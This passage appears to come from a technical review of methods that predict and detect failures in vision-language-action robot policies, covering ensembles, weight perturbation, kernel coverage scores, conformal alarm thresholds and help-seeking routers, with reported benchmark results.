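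The gain from temporal-difference training also depends on the network. For a network without memory, this training lowered AUROC in all six settings. Internal states are not always necessary either. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the team's predictor that used only token probabilities, also trained by temporal difference, beat the internal-state predictor in the table on both measures.

### Finding the step where a rollout goes wrong

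Labelling every step of a failed rollout as a failure also mislabels the steps that went well. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, the grasp counts as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector that avoids this problem while still using only final outcomes.

Their main loss compares one failed rollout with one successful rollout. If $s_t$ is the detector's score at step $t$, the loss is

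$$\max\Big(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\Big),$$

where $m$ is a margin. Somewhere in the failed rollout, the score must rise well above its highest point in the successful one, but the loss doesn't specify where. A second loss finds the sharpest jump in the failed rollout's score and pushes the average after the jump above the average before it. In LIBERO-10, this jump came on average within 2% of the rollout's length of the point where a language model, watching the video, placed the start of the failure.

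Park and colleagues measured the detector's balanced accuracy on new tasks. It scored 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0 on LIBERO-10, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. The difference was larger on a physical xArm running π0.5. In tasks with cubes, SAFE-MLP fell from 0.99 on familiar tasks to 0.80 on new ones, while the new detector fell from 0.97 to 0.91. In kitchen tasks, the new detector scored 0.97 on both familiar and new tasks.

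Better training can therefore make a detector transfer more reliably to new tasks, but not on every benchmark. On VLABench, which is also simulated, the same method's score fell from 0.86 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones.

### When the predictor is out of distribution

Developers had already fine-tuned each policy on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so the new tasks in those experiments were new only to the predictor. A moved camera is a harder test because it can change both the policy's behaviour and the predictor's inputs. The predictor then receives internal activity unlike anything in its training data, and it can be confidently wrong for the same reasons as the policy.

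In the clearest example of a predictor failing outside its training conditions, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on OpenVLA's token probabilities in LIBERO and applied it to OpenVLA on the physical WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. The same kind of predictor trained on the WidowX arm had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192 on new tasks. Moving from LIBERO to the WidowX arm was an extreme change of robot, scene and action scale, but developers would face the same change if they trained a predictor in simulation to avoid collecting failures on a real robot.

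Alarm thresholds can fail after smaller changes, as SAFECAST's did for π0. *SAFE* sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, which uses scores from successful rollouts to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On new tasks, *SAFE* reports false alarm rates above the limit in three of five settings.

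The obvious remedy is to train the predictor on failures from many conditions, but these are hard to collect. Collecting 30 failures per task, as SAFE did on the Franka arm, takes about 60 attempts if the policy succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it takes about 300 attempts, or ten hours of robot time per task at two minutes each, and at 99% it takes about 3,000. Some failures also break things. VLAConf needs only a handful of failures per suite, but it needs new ones for every change in conditions.

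Developers may also have to train a new predictor when they update the policy, since retraining the policy can change what its internal activity indicates. SAFE trained separate detectors for two versions of π0 that had been trained to control different robots, because the two versions represented their inputs differently.

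## Experiments with ensembles, weight perturbation and distance from the training data

Most success predictors learn from failed rollouts. Other methods instead try to measure epistemic uncertainty by identifying situations that the training data cover poorly, on the assumption that the policy is more likely to fail there. They are good at detecting that a task has no demonstrations, but much worse at predicting which attempts at a familiar task will fail.

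### Why separately trained policies disagree

Deep ensembles, a method from 2017, train copies of a network on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently for each copy, and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The copies make similar predictions where there are many demonstrations, because they all have to fit the same data. Where there are none, the loss doesn't constrain the predictions, so each copy extrapolates differently.

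This differs from sampling several movements from one policy. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of one copy, the total variance of a movement $a$ after observation $o$ splits into two parts, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* sets out:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o,\theta)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid o,\theta]\big).$$

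The first term is the average spread within each copy, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variation between the copies' average movements, which is epistemic uncertainty.

Half the operators pass the bottle on the left (–1) and half on the right (+1). If two copies of the policy have both learned this split, each has an average movement of 0 and a variance of 1, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the camera has moved, and one copy always goes left while the other always goes right, neither copy's own movements vary, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The total variance is 1 in both cases, so only a comparison between copies can distinguish the two cases.

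Copies can also agree where they have no data, which weakens the argument. Keller and colleagues note that the members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions. Robot policies trained on the same data could learn the same shortcut. For example, two copies trained on the same 50 nearly identical demonstrations might both fetch the bowl when told to fetch the plate, and their agreement would be mistaken for certainty.

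### Velocity-field disagreement

Training a large VLA from scratch several times to build an ensemble would take too much compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* instead fine-tunes one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different orders, then compares the two copies with a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

The score uses the velocities that flow-matching policies compute. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the velocities of the two policies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of movements is

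$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v_1(x_s,s,o)-v_2(x_s,s,o)\big\|^2\,ds,$$

where $x_s$ is the half-formed movement that the first policy has reached at time $s$. The equation is exact for ideal velocity fields and an approximation for trained networks.

The first policy turns noise into a movement as usual. At each intermediate step, the second policy computes its own velocity at the same point. VFD adds up the squared differences, weighted by $s/(1-s)$, then repeats this with the policies' roles reversed and averages the two results. The weight is 0.25 at $s=0.2$ and 4 at $s=0.8$, so the same difference counts 16 times as much at the later step, when most of the noise has gone.

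The test of VFD as a failure detector used an alarm threshold that about 10% of successful rollouts in familiar conditions would exceed. Setting this threshold required no failed rollouts. VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 across a simulated pushing task, LIBERO-Plus and a physical Franka arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The best alternative, which measures only how unusual the policy's observations are, averaged 0.64. On the physical arm alone, VFD scored 0.73 over 152 rollouts.

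The false-alarm rate rose well above 10% under distribution shift. With new camera viewpoints in LIBERO-Plus, VFD caught 90% of the failures but also flagged 46% of the successes. With new backgrounds, it caught 94% and flagged 40%. Two detectors that measure only how unusual the observations are flagged even more of the successes under new viewpoints, 68% and 78%. The policy often succeeded in unfamiliar conditions, so an operator who relied on these alarms would have stopped many rollouts unnecessarily.

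Running the second policy lengthened each planning step on the physical arm from 170 to about 260 milliseconds. An ensemble of four raised balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78 but made planning take about 2.5 times as long as with one policy.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

If VFD is high where demonstrations are missing, it should also indicate where to collect more. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* tests this with a procedure called SAVE. In each round, SAVE scores the uncertainty of a pool of possible starting arrangements and averages the scores for each task to get $U_k$. It then draws tasks with probability proportional to $U_k^{\tau}$. At $\tau=2.5$, the setting that worked best for SmolVLA, SAVE draws a task about 5.7 times as often as one with half its average uncertainty. For each draw, it selects the most uncertain starting arrangement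 in that task for a new demonstration. Both copies of the policy then train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

On the physical arm, the tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, and put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. After 150 requested demonstrations, average success was 47% with SAVE and 39% with the next-best method, choosing demonstrations at random. These figures include partial credit for completing some stages of a task. Each measurement used only 30 rollouts, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance.

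The simulated results are stronger. On LIBERO-10, SmolVLA averaged 66.1% over the last three rounds with SAVE and 52.6% with random choice. Two larger policies gained about eight and ten percentage points.

### Altering the weights instead of training a second policy

Adding random noise to a policy's weights produces a slightly different copy, which takes less compute than training a second policy. On the physical arm, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 with this noisy copy, compared with 0.73 with the ensemble.

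*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* takes this idea further. For a weight matrix $W$ with $n$ inputs, it creates the altered copy number $k$ with

$$W^{(k)}=W+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\top}.$$

The matrices $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ contain random numbers and have only 64 columns each, so together they take far less memory than a full matrix of changes. $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The original policy and four altered copies each plan a movement from the same starting noise. The uncertainty score is the variance between the five plans, averaged over coordinates and time steps. The robot executes only the original policy's plan.

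Weight perturbation assumes that small changes to the weights should barely affect a movement that the training data firmly determine. It only imitates an ensemble, because the altered copies were not themselves trained on the demonstrations. Their disagreement measures how sensitive the output is to random weight changes, which may differ from how much other well-trained policies would disagree.

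The team tested π0.5 in 6,000 LIBERO-PRO rollouts, with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance and their surroundings in each of the four suites. The perturbation score averaged a failure AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of five samples from the unaltered policy. It beat sampling in all 12 combinations of change and suite. For moved objects in the Object suite, where sampling was slightly worse than guessing, the perturbation score reached 0.640.

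The perturbation score had a less consistent advantage over another single-policy score, the entropy of the sampled gripper positions. This entropy mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, but it averaged 0.843 and beat the perturbation score in 6 of the 12 combinations. A score that is theoretically better at measuring epistemic uncertainty therefore did not always predict failure better.

The method also needs a suitable $\sigma$. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a physical robot, where raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.400. The team chose these values using labelled successes and failures, so the method needs some failures for tuning even though it needs no training.

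In the physical test, π0.5 had learned to put a green cup in a box and was tested with a black one. Across 30 successes and 20 failures, the perturbation score had an AUROC of 0.862, while a novelty detector called random network distillation reached 0.948. The detector trains a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, using the policy's internal activity in successful rollouts as input. The copy should be less accurate on unfamiliar activity, so its error serves as the score. With only 20 failures, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The same detector averaged only 0.736 on LIBERO-PRO, so novelty may also predict failure better when there is only one task and one unfamiliar object.

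### VLA-FAIL

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when either of two signals passes its threshold. It uses no additional policies or repeated sampling.

The first signal is how far the policy's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. For each movement $i$ in the plan, let $f_i$ be the values in the policy's last layer, and let $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ be their mean and covariance over the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

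$$d_i^2=(f_i-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(f_i-\mu_i).$$

This distance accounts for how much each value normally varies. If the values vary independently, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance when the value's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.25 when it is 2. The detector uses the largest distance in the plan. It always computes the values from the same starting noise, so they change only when the observation does.

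The second signal compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, much as ActProbe does. VLA-FAIL divides the mismatch by the range of movement in the current plan, because a one-centimetre difference matters more during a careful grasp than during a fast swing. It then averages over time, since a robot may change its plan once for good reason.

Together, the two signals add about one millisecond to π0.5's 77-millisecond planning step. Seligmann and colleagues tested the signals on six physical tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a score catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For π0.5, their published results average 0.83 for consistency alone, 0.72 for distance alone and 0.77 for the two combined. For X-VLA, another flow-matching policy, consistency alone and the two combined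 both average about 0.94.

These averages don't show that adding distance makes detection more accurate. Seligmann and colleagues prefer to combine consistency and distance because the two signals detect different failures. Consistency works well when the arm becomes jerky, while distance can detect an arm that keeps repeating the same failed movement. With X-VLA, the combination also tended to raise alarms earlier.

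Neither signal is likely to catch a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, as Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge.

### Measuring coverage with a single policy

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues at Leipzig University tested whether a single policy could match VFD. Their method uses the policy's internal activity to calculate how well the demonstrations cover a situation. VLAConf estimates the number of similar demonstration steps for a similar purpose.

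Let $z$ be the policy's internal activity in the new situation and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ its activity in the demonstrations, after standard rescaling. The similarity between two situations is

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activity and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The constant $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. The uncertainty score is the kernel variance,

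$$u(z)=1-\mathbf{k}_z^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_z,$$

where $\mathbf{k}_z$ lists the similarities between the new situation and each demonstration, $K$ contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The formula gives the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby examples.

With one demonstration, the formula reduces to $u=1-k^2/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda=0.001$, the score is about 0.001 for an identical situation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.99 at a similarity of 0.1. A second copy of the same demonstration would barely change the 0.75, because the term with $K$ accounts for the overlap. The formula doesn't use actions or outcomes, so fitting it requires no examples of failure and no additional training.

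Keller and colleagues tested two versions with SmolVLA. KV-CTX reads activity in the vision-language part of the network, and KV-DEC reads it in the part that generates movements. They repeated the SAVE experiment with three random seeds. Before any new demonstrations were requested, the policy had trained on 30 tasks from other suites and three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with no demonstrations for the other seven.

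For each score, the table shows the success rate after 75 requested demonstrations, the computing time needed to score 500 starting situations, and how closely the score's ranking of the ten tasks matched their failure rates.

| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Final success rate | Scoring time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 38.8 |
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.8 |
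| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 8.9 |
| Random choice | 1 | – | 54.7% | – |

The kernel scores did about as well as VFD. KV-CTX took about one fiftieth as long as VFD, and KV-DEC took about a quarter as long. Three seeds are too few to show that the methods are equally good. VFD's final success rate was also lower than the 67.1% in the original SAVE experiment.

Some of the advantage over random choice may come from avoiding duplicates. Under SAVE's rules, a method can request a demonstration that the policy already has. Of the 75 random requests, 46 on average produced a new demonstration, compared with 69 for VFD and all 75 for each kernel score. The earlier simulated SAVE experiments used the same rule, so their large gains over random choice may also come partly from avoiding duplicates.

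### A count of demonstrations does as well

Keller and colleagues then tried a much simpler score, $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations the policy has for the task. Its rank correlation with task failure was 0.82, at least as high as that of any other score they tested.

The reason is clearest in the results from before the policy got new demonstrations, when it almost always failed the seven tasks it had never trained on and succeeded in 70 to 88% of rollouts on the other three. Any score that separates these two groups will have a high correlation, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. VFD's correlation of 0.71 in the original study came from the same kind of test, so it is weak evidence that VFD can warn of individual failures. VFD's failure-detection results are better evidence, because the team set the thresholds separately for each task.

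The number of demonstrations cannot replace these scores during deployment, because nobody can look it up for a kitchen the robot has never seen. It is therefore still useful to detect gaps in the training data from the robot's observations. But a score should do more than detect gaps before anyone relies on it to choose between two attempts at the same task.

To test this, Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting arrangements per task, after ten rounds of random data collection. Within a task, scores from the first observation had the following AUROCs for predicting failure.

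| Score | Failure AUROC within a task |
|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.61 |
| KV-CTX | 0.57 |
| VFD | 0.55 |
| GU, another two-policy score | 0.54 |

Scores based on the entropy of a single policy's predictions were near or below chance.

About 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting arrangement, which no score that uses only the first observation can predict. But the scores also missed some of the predictable variation. In a related test, Keller and colleagues used each score to decide which starting arrangements to give to a stronger policy. KV-DEC achieved 11% of the best possible improvement over random choice and VFD achieved 7%. Choosing arrangements based on how each of the two policies had done in one earlier attempt achieved 27%.

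### Deliberate changes within a task

Standard LIBERO arrangements hardly differ within a task, so Keller and colleagues created larger differences. They trained new policies on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks and then altered the camera images, the instruction, the scene or the robot's reading of its own position. They first tested how well each score distinguished altered starting situations from unaltered ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of the changes.

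| Change | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the instruction | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Noise in both images | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target object rotated by 90° | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Position reading off by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects absent from the scene | 1.00 | 0.97 |

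When the instruction referred to absent objects, the words and the scene were each familiar. Separate kernel scores for the two cameras, the instruction and the robot's position all had an AUROC of 0.50, so only scores that used the combined information could detect the mismatch. For other changes, the separate scores can help locate the unfamiliar input. When the wrist camera went black, its score had an AUROC of 1.00, while the other three stayed at 0.50. An operator could then check that camera first, though nobody has yet tested whether this helps in practice.

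Small changes during a rollout are harder to detect. When the main camera shifted by 2 cm and 3° partway through a task, the scores' AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

In a second test, Keller and colleagues ran the policy with 12 of these kinds of change and with none. The failure AUROC within a task rose to 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD, much higher than the 0.55 to 0.61 for ordinary arrangements. But these values depend on the choice of changes. Some, such as a blacked-out wrist camera, caused complete failure and were very easy to detect, so including more of them would raise the AUROC.

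### Unfamiliar situations and failures

A situation can be unfamiliar without being harmful. Mild noise in the camera images clearly raised the separate wrist-camera score (AUROC 0.82) but caused no observed loss of success. The effects of other changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly ranged from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to total failure. An alarm threshold on such a score can't separate these cases.

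The opposite error, missing a change that harms the policy's performance, is more dangerous. Some changes to the scene lowered performance by about 40 percentage points, but KV-DEC detected them only moderately well. This is probably because moving an object changes only a small part of the image but requires a different movement, while noise changes every pixel without affecting the correct movement. The kernel variance measures how far the policy's internal activity has shifted, regardless of the effect on the task. A score near zero shows only that the demonstrations contain similar situations, and the policy may still not have learned to handle them.

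The changes that were detected more strongly also tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. This makes unfamiliarity a reasonable warning sign, but the evidence comes from one small policy in one simulator, with changes that the researchers chose. Keller and colleagues also did not test whether the scores rise early enough during a rollout to prevent a failure.

Whether a policy should ask for help also depends on how well the helper handles the same conditions. When the wrist camera was blacked out, a second policy trained on such images succeeded in 50% of rollouts, while the original always failed. When something partly covered the target object, the second policy's success rate was nine percentage points lower than the original's, so handing over the task would have caused more failures.

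## Experiments with stopping and asking for help

A risk score helps only if something happens when it gets too high. The robot could stop, ask a person, or spend longer working out what to do. If the score is a calibrated probability of failure $p$, the choice of threshold depends only on costs. Suppose that a stop costs $S$, an undetected failure costs $L$, and stopping always prevents the failure. The robot should then stop when

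$$pL>S,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{S}{L}.$$

If checking on the robot takes a person one minute and sweeping up a broken glass takes 20, the robot should stop and ask for help when the risk of breaking a glass reaches 5%. Few of the scores described so far are calibrated well enough for this, especially under distribution shift. Many researchers therefore use conformal prediction, which works with any score and is how SAFE sets its thresholds.

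### A conformal threshold

Suppose a robot has completed $n=99$ successful rollouts, and one records the highest risk score in each. To flag at most a share $\alpha=0.1$ of future successes, sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at position

$$r=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil100\times0.9\rceil=90.$$

The alarm sounds when a new rollout's score exceeds this 90th smallest value.

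This works because if nothing sets a new successful rollout apart from the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when added to theirs. It exceeds the threshold only at ranks 91 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. With 99 rollouts, the true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points. With only eight rollouts, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. Lyu and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting the threshold to infinity in such cases, so the alarm would never sound.

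The argument relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Moving the camera breaks this assumption because the new rollout differs systematically from the other 99. If the move raised the score of every successful rollout by the gap between the 50th and 90th smallest calibration scores, about half of all successes would trigger the alarm. A shift could also lower the scores, which would let more failures through. In both cases the threshold stays the same, and the method gives the operator no warning that the 10% false alarm rate no longer holds.

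The calculation sets no limit on missed failures, even in familiar conditions, because it includes no failed rollouts. A score drawn at random would meet the 10% target but catch only 10% of failures.

Calibrating the threshold on cases where the robot needed help limits missed failures instead, but it doesn't limit false alarms. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested such a threshold on the token entropy of π0-FAST, aiming to catch at least 80% of the steps where the robot needed help. In familiar conditions the threshold caught 82% of these steps, but only 32% of the requests for help it triggered were justified. With new objects and rearranged scenes, it caught only 75%.

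### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes sounds useful. Suppose the robot fails in 3% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts there are 30 failures, of which the detector catches 24, and 970 successes, of which it flags 97. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{24}{24+97}\approx0.20.$$

Only about one alarm in five is real, and the detector still misses six failures. If the robot failed half the time, 89% of its alarms would be real. Many experiments in this field use policies that fail about that often, so their alarms look more reliable than they would on a robot good enough to sell. Improving the policy without improving the detector makes each alarm less likely to be real.

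Such a detector stops the robot 121 times to prevent 24 failures, so it is still worth having if a failure is more than about five times as bad as a stop. The harder problem is that a person who finds nothing wrong four times out of five may stop checking. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of successful runs would make 71% of the alarms real.

### How alarms hold up under shift

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that needs only successful examples. Its best-performing score, logpZO, comes from a flow network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations.

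FAIL-Detect sets a threshold for each moment of the task by adding a margin to the average score of successful rollouts at that moment. It uses conformal prediction to choose the margins so that a new successful rollout stays below the threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability.

Xu and colleagues tested diffusion and flow-matching policies, but no VLAs. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed physical robot. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, which an operator would not know in advance.

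In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the camera jumped 10 cm upward during the rollout. On the physical robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel it had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it, and in another task they replaced the usual white or gray towel with a green one. But here, with thresholds from familiar conditions, most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including the successes. Thresholds from successful rollouts in the new setting worked better, but someone has to collect those rollouts first. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of these false alarms may have detected poor movement.

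Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare the detector for shift in advance. Their method, SAFECAST, alters familiar scenes by adding distracting objects or rewording the instruction, then reruns the policy. It uses these rollouts to train a SAFE detector and set its thresholds. As described earlier, using the rollouts only to set thresholds barely helped π0 on a physical robot. The table shows F1 scores under shift, averaged over nine alarm settings, when the detector is also trained on them.

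| Policy and setting | Always predicting failure | SAFE | Altered scenes in training only | Altered scenes in training and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical Franka arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Training on altered scenes helped in all four settings, but for π0 on the physical arm, no version of the detector, at any alarm setting, beat a rule that always predicts failure. That rule does well on F1 because failures were common, but it would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. The thresholds for π0 on the physical arm were also based on only 14 successful rollouts from familiar scenes and nine from altered ones.

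In simulation, adding changes in lighting and table texture to the distracting objects and paraphrases generally made results worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they prepared for.

INSIGHT replaces the simple entropy threshold with a small trained network. For every action token that π0-FAST generates, the network receives the entropy, the token's log probability and two other estimates of uncertainty. It uses these to predict whether the robot should ask for help at that step. Karli and colleagues trained one version on labels for every step, with a person marking whether the planned movement would advance the task, and another only on whether each rollout succeeded.

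In familiar conditions on a physical xArm, the version of INSIGHT trained with step labels caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. With rearranged scenes and new objects, 73% of its requests were still justified, but it caught only 43% of the steps where the robot needed help. Missing these steps is more dangerous than stopping too often, as FAIL-Detect's thresholds tended to do on the physical robot. When INSIGHT's training data included rollouts with rearranged scenes and new objects, it caught 70% of the steps in a test that mixed familiar and altered scenes.

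The two versions also differ in how often they would interrupt someone. The version with step labels triggered about seven help requests per failed rollout and 0.7 per successful one. The version trained on outcomes triggered 1.6 per failure and 0.1 per success, but its first request in a failed rollout came later, at about the eighth step instead of between the fifth and sixth.

A detector can also do well on one set of tasks and poorly on another without any deliberate shift. SentryVLA's monitor, which in the earlier experiment paused the arm before it overreached, had an AUROC of 0.97 on new tasks in the LIBERO-Object suite, but 0.58 on those in Spatial, 0.60 in Goal and 0.71 in LIBERO-10.

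### Whether stopping or asking improves the outcome

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late or if nobody can help. To measure how much an alarm helps, an experiment has to let it change what the robot does. VLAConf's simulated handover test did this and raised success. The referrals in the Leipzig study achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) use a router to decide whether the robot should act, think or abstain before it first moves. The router takes features of the first image and the instruction from the policy's vision-language backbone and measures how far they are from those of past successes. A small network then makes the decision. It learns when to act from successful rollouts and when to abstain from failed ones. Since there are no natural examples of when to think, Izzo and colleagues made some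 by blending the features of successes and failures.

If the router selects "think", the vision-language model describes the objects in the scene and breaks the task into smaller goals. The system adds this text to the instruction and scores the situation again. The robot proceeds only if the new score falls in the "act" range, and otherwise it declines the task.

Izzo and colleagues ran SmolVLA on a small physical arm and compared 30 rollouts with the router to 30 without it in each of three conditions. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

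| Condition | Successes without router | Successes with router | Failures with router | Tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 27 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar tasks with new distracting objects | 11 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Unknown objects or ambiguous instructions | 2 | 4 | 1 | 25 |

Failures fell from 50 to 2, while successes rose only from 40 to 48. The router mostly turned failures into refusals. It declined 40 tasks, and Izzo and colleagues judge that 34 of them would have failed. This improves safety, but someone still has to do the declined tasks.

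Their simulated tests on LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO gave a similar result. Over 1,440 rollouts with SmolVLA and π0, failures fell from 803 to 50 and successes rose from 637 to 708, with 682 refusals, 641 of which avoided a failure. The router had not trained on LIBERO-PRO, so this is good evidence that decisions to stop can remain reliable under some kinds of shift.

SmolVLA almost always failed when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects or changed the task, which made the test easier for the router. It could be right nearly every time by recognising these kinds of change and declining, and it declined 236 of 240 such rollouts. The benefit of thinking is less certain than the benefit of refusing. π0 gained 48 successes, but it acted after thinking in only 51 rollouts. If the other rollouts had ended the same way in both runs, nearly all of those 51 would have had to change from failure to success, so chance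 probably explains part of the gain.

The router decides only once, so it can't react if somebody bumps the table halfway through the task.

Asking a question makes sense when the robot could do the task but it is unclear which outcome the person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering, a system that treats this case separately from a lack of skill. A diffusion policy proposes ten possible movements, and a network called a world model predicts the camera images that would follow each one. A vision-language model describes these results in words, then assigns a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above".

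Conformal prediction sets the minimum probability an option needs to stay on the list. For example, if the person asks for a block in "my dominant-hand side hole", the model might give 0.42 to the left hole, 0.39 to the right and 0.15 to none of the above. With a cutoff of 0.3, both holes stay on the list and the robot asks which one the person means. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement by remote control, and the correction becomes training data.

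Yuan and colleagues set the cutoff with 80 calibration examples, aiming to keep every correct option on the list 85% of the time. They then gave a physical arm 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in one of two bins. It succeeded 10 times with an uncalibrated version of the steering method, 13 times when it could ask questions, and 16 times after training on the corrections. For inserting a block, the counts were 8, 11 and 14. Each increase is small enough to be chance on its own, but the pattern is the same in both tasks and in simulation.

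People also had to do less, intervening in 6% of steps in the cup task, compared with 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request for help. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step because answering is easier than steering the arm. Their test instructions came from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so the experiment does not show whether the cutoff would still work under a distribution shift. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of the imagined results are accurate, which is least likely in an unfamiliar scene.

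SentryVLA improves outcomes by choosing a better movement instead of stopping. It seems to be a later version of a method called ReconVLA, whose full title closely resembles *An Uncertainty-Guided and Failure-Aware Vision-Language-Action Model Control Framework for Robotics*, a master's thesis by Chen (2025), one of SentryVLA's two lead authors. On LIBERO-Object, choosing the movement with the smallest predicted deviation from ten candidates raised π0's success rate from 56% to 73%. Averaging the ten candidates gave 66%.

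The conformal part of the method does not explain this gain, because it adds the same correction to every candidate's predicted deviation and so leaves their order unchanged. The resulting bound applies to a candidate drawn at random, not to the one that looks best out of ten. It also limits the distance from the demonstrator's movement, not the risk of failure.

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) presented a robot that stops and waits for help when its VLA assesses that it can't do a task. According to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig's team then trains the VLA on the situations where it was unsure, storing each new skill in a separate add-on so that it does not overwrite old ones. TUM reports that this reduces the training needed by up to 20%. The announcement does not include rates of missed failures or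 unnecessary stops with which to compare the robot to the systems above.

### Stopping while holding something

A robot with an empty gripper can usually stop safely, so declining a task before the first movement is usually safe. But many failures begin during a grasp or while the robot is carrying something, when stopping can cause an accident.

Freezing with the gripper closed is reasonable for a sealed carton, but not for a pan over a hot stove or a cup that has already begun to tip. Opening the gripper drops the object. Putting it down requires a clear surface and a sensible movement, but the monitor has just flagged the policy that would normally choose that movement. A safer design would hand control to a separate, simpler controller, which could, for example, lower the arm slowly until a force sensor registers contact, provided the system has checked the space below.

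The warning also has to arrive early enough. π0 can plan a second of movement at a time. If the robot completes each plan before the monitor takes another reading, a warning can come up to a second late, and an arm moving at 20 cm per second would travel another 20 cm. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated examples, two arms pass a hammer between them and the alarm sounds when they drop it. This counts as a correct detection under the standard measures, even though it comes too late to prevent the drop.

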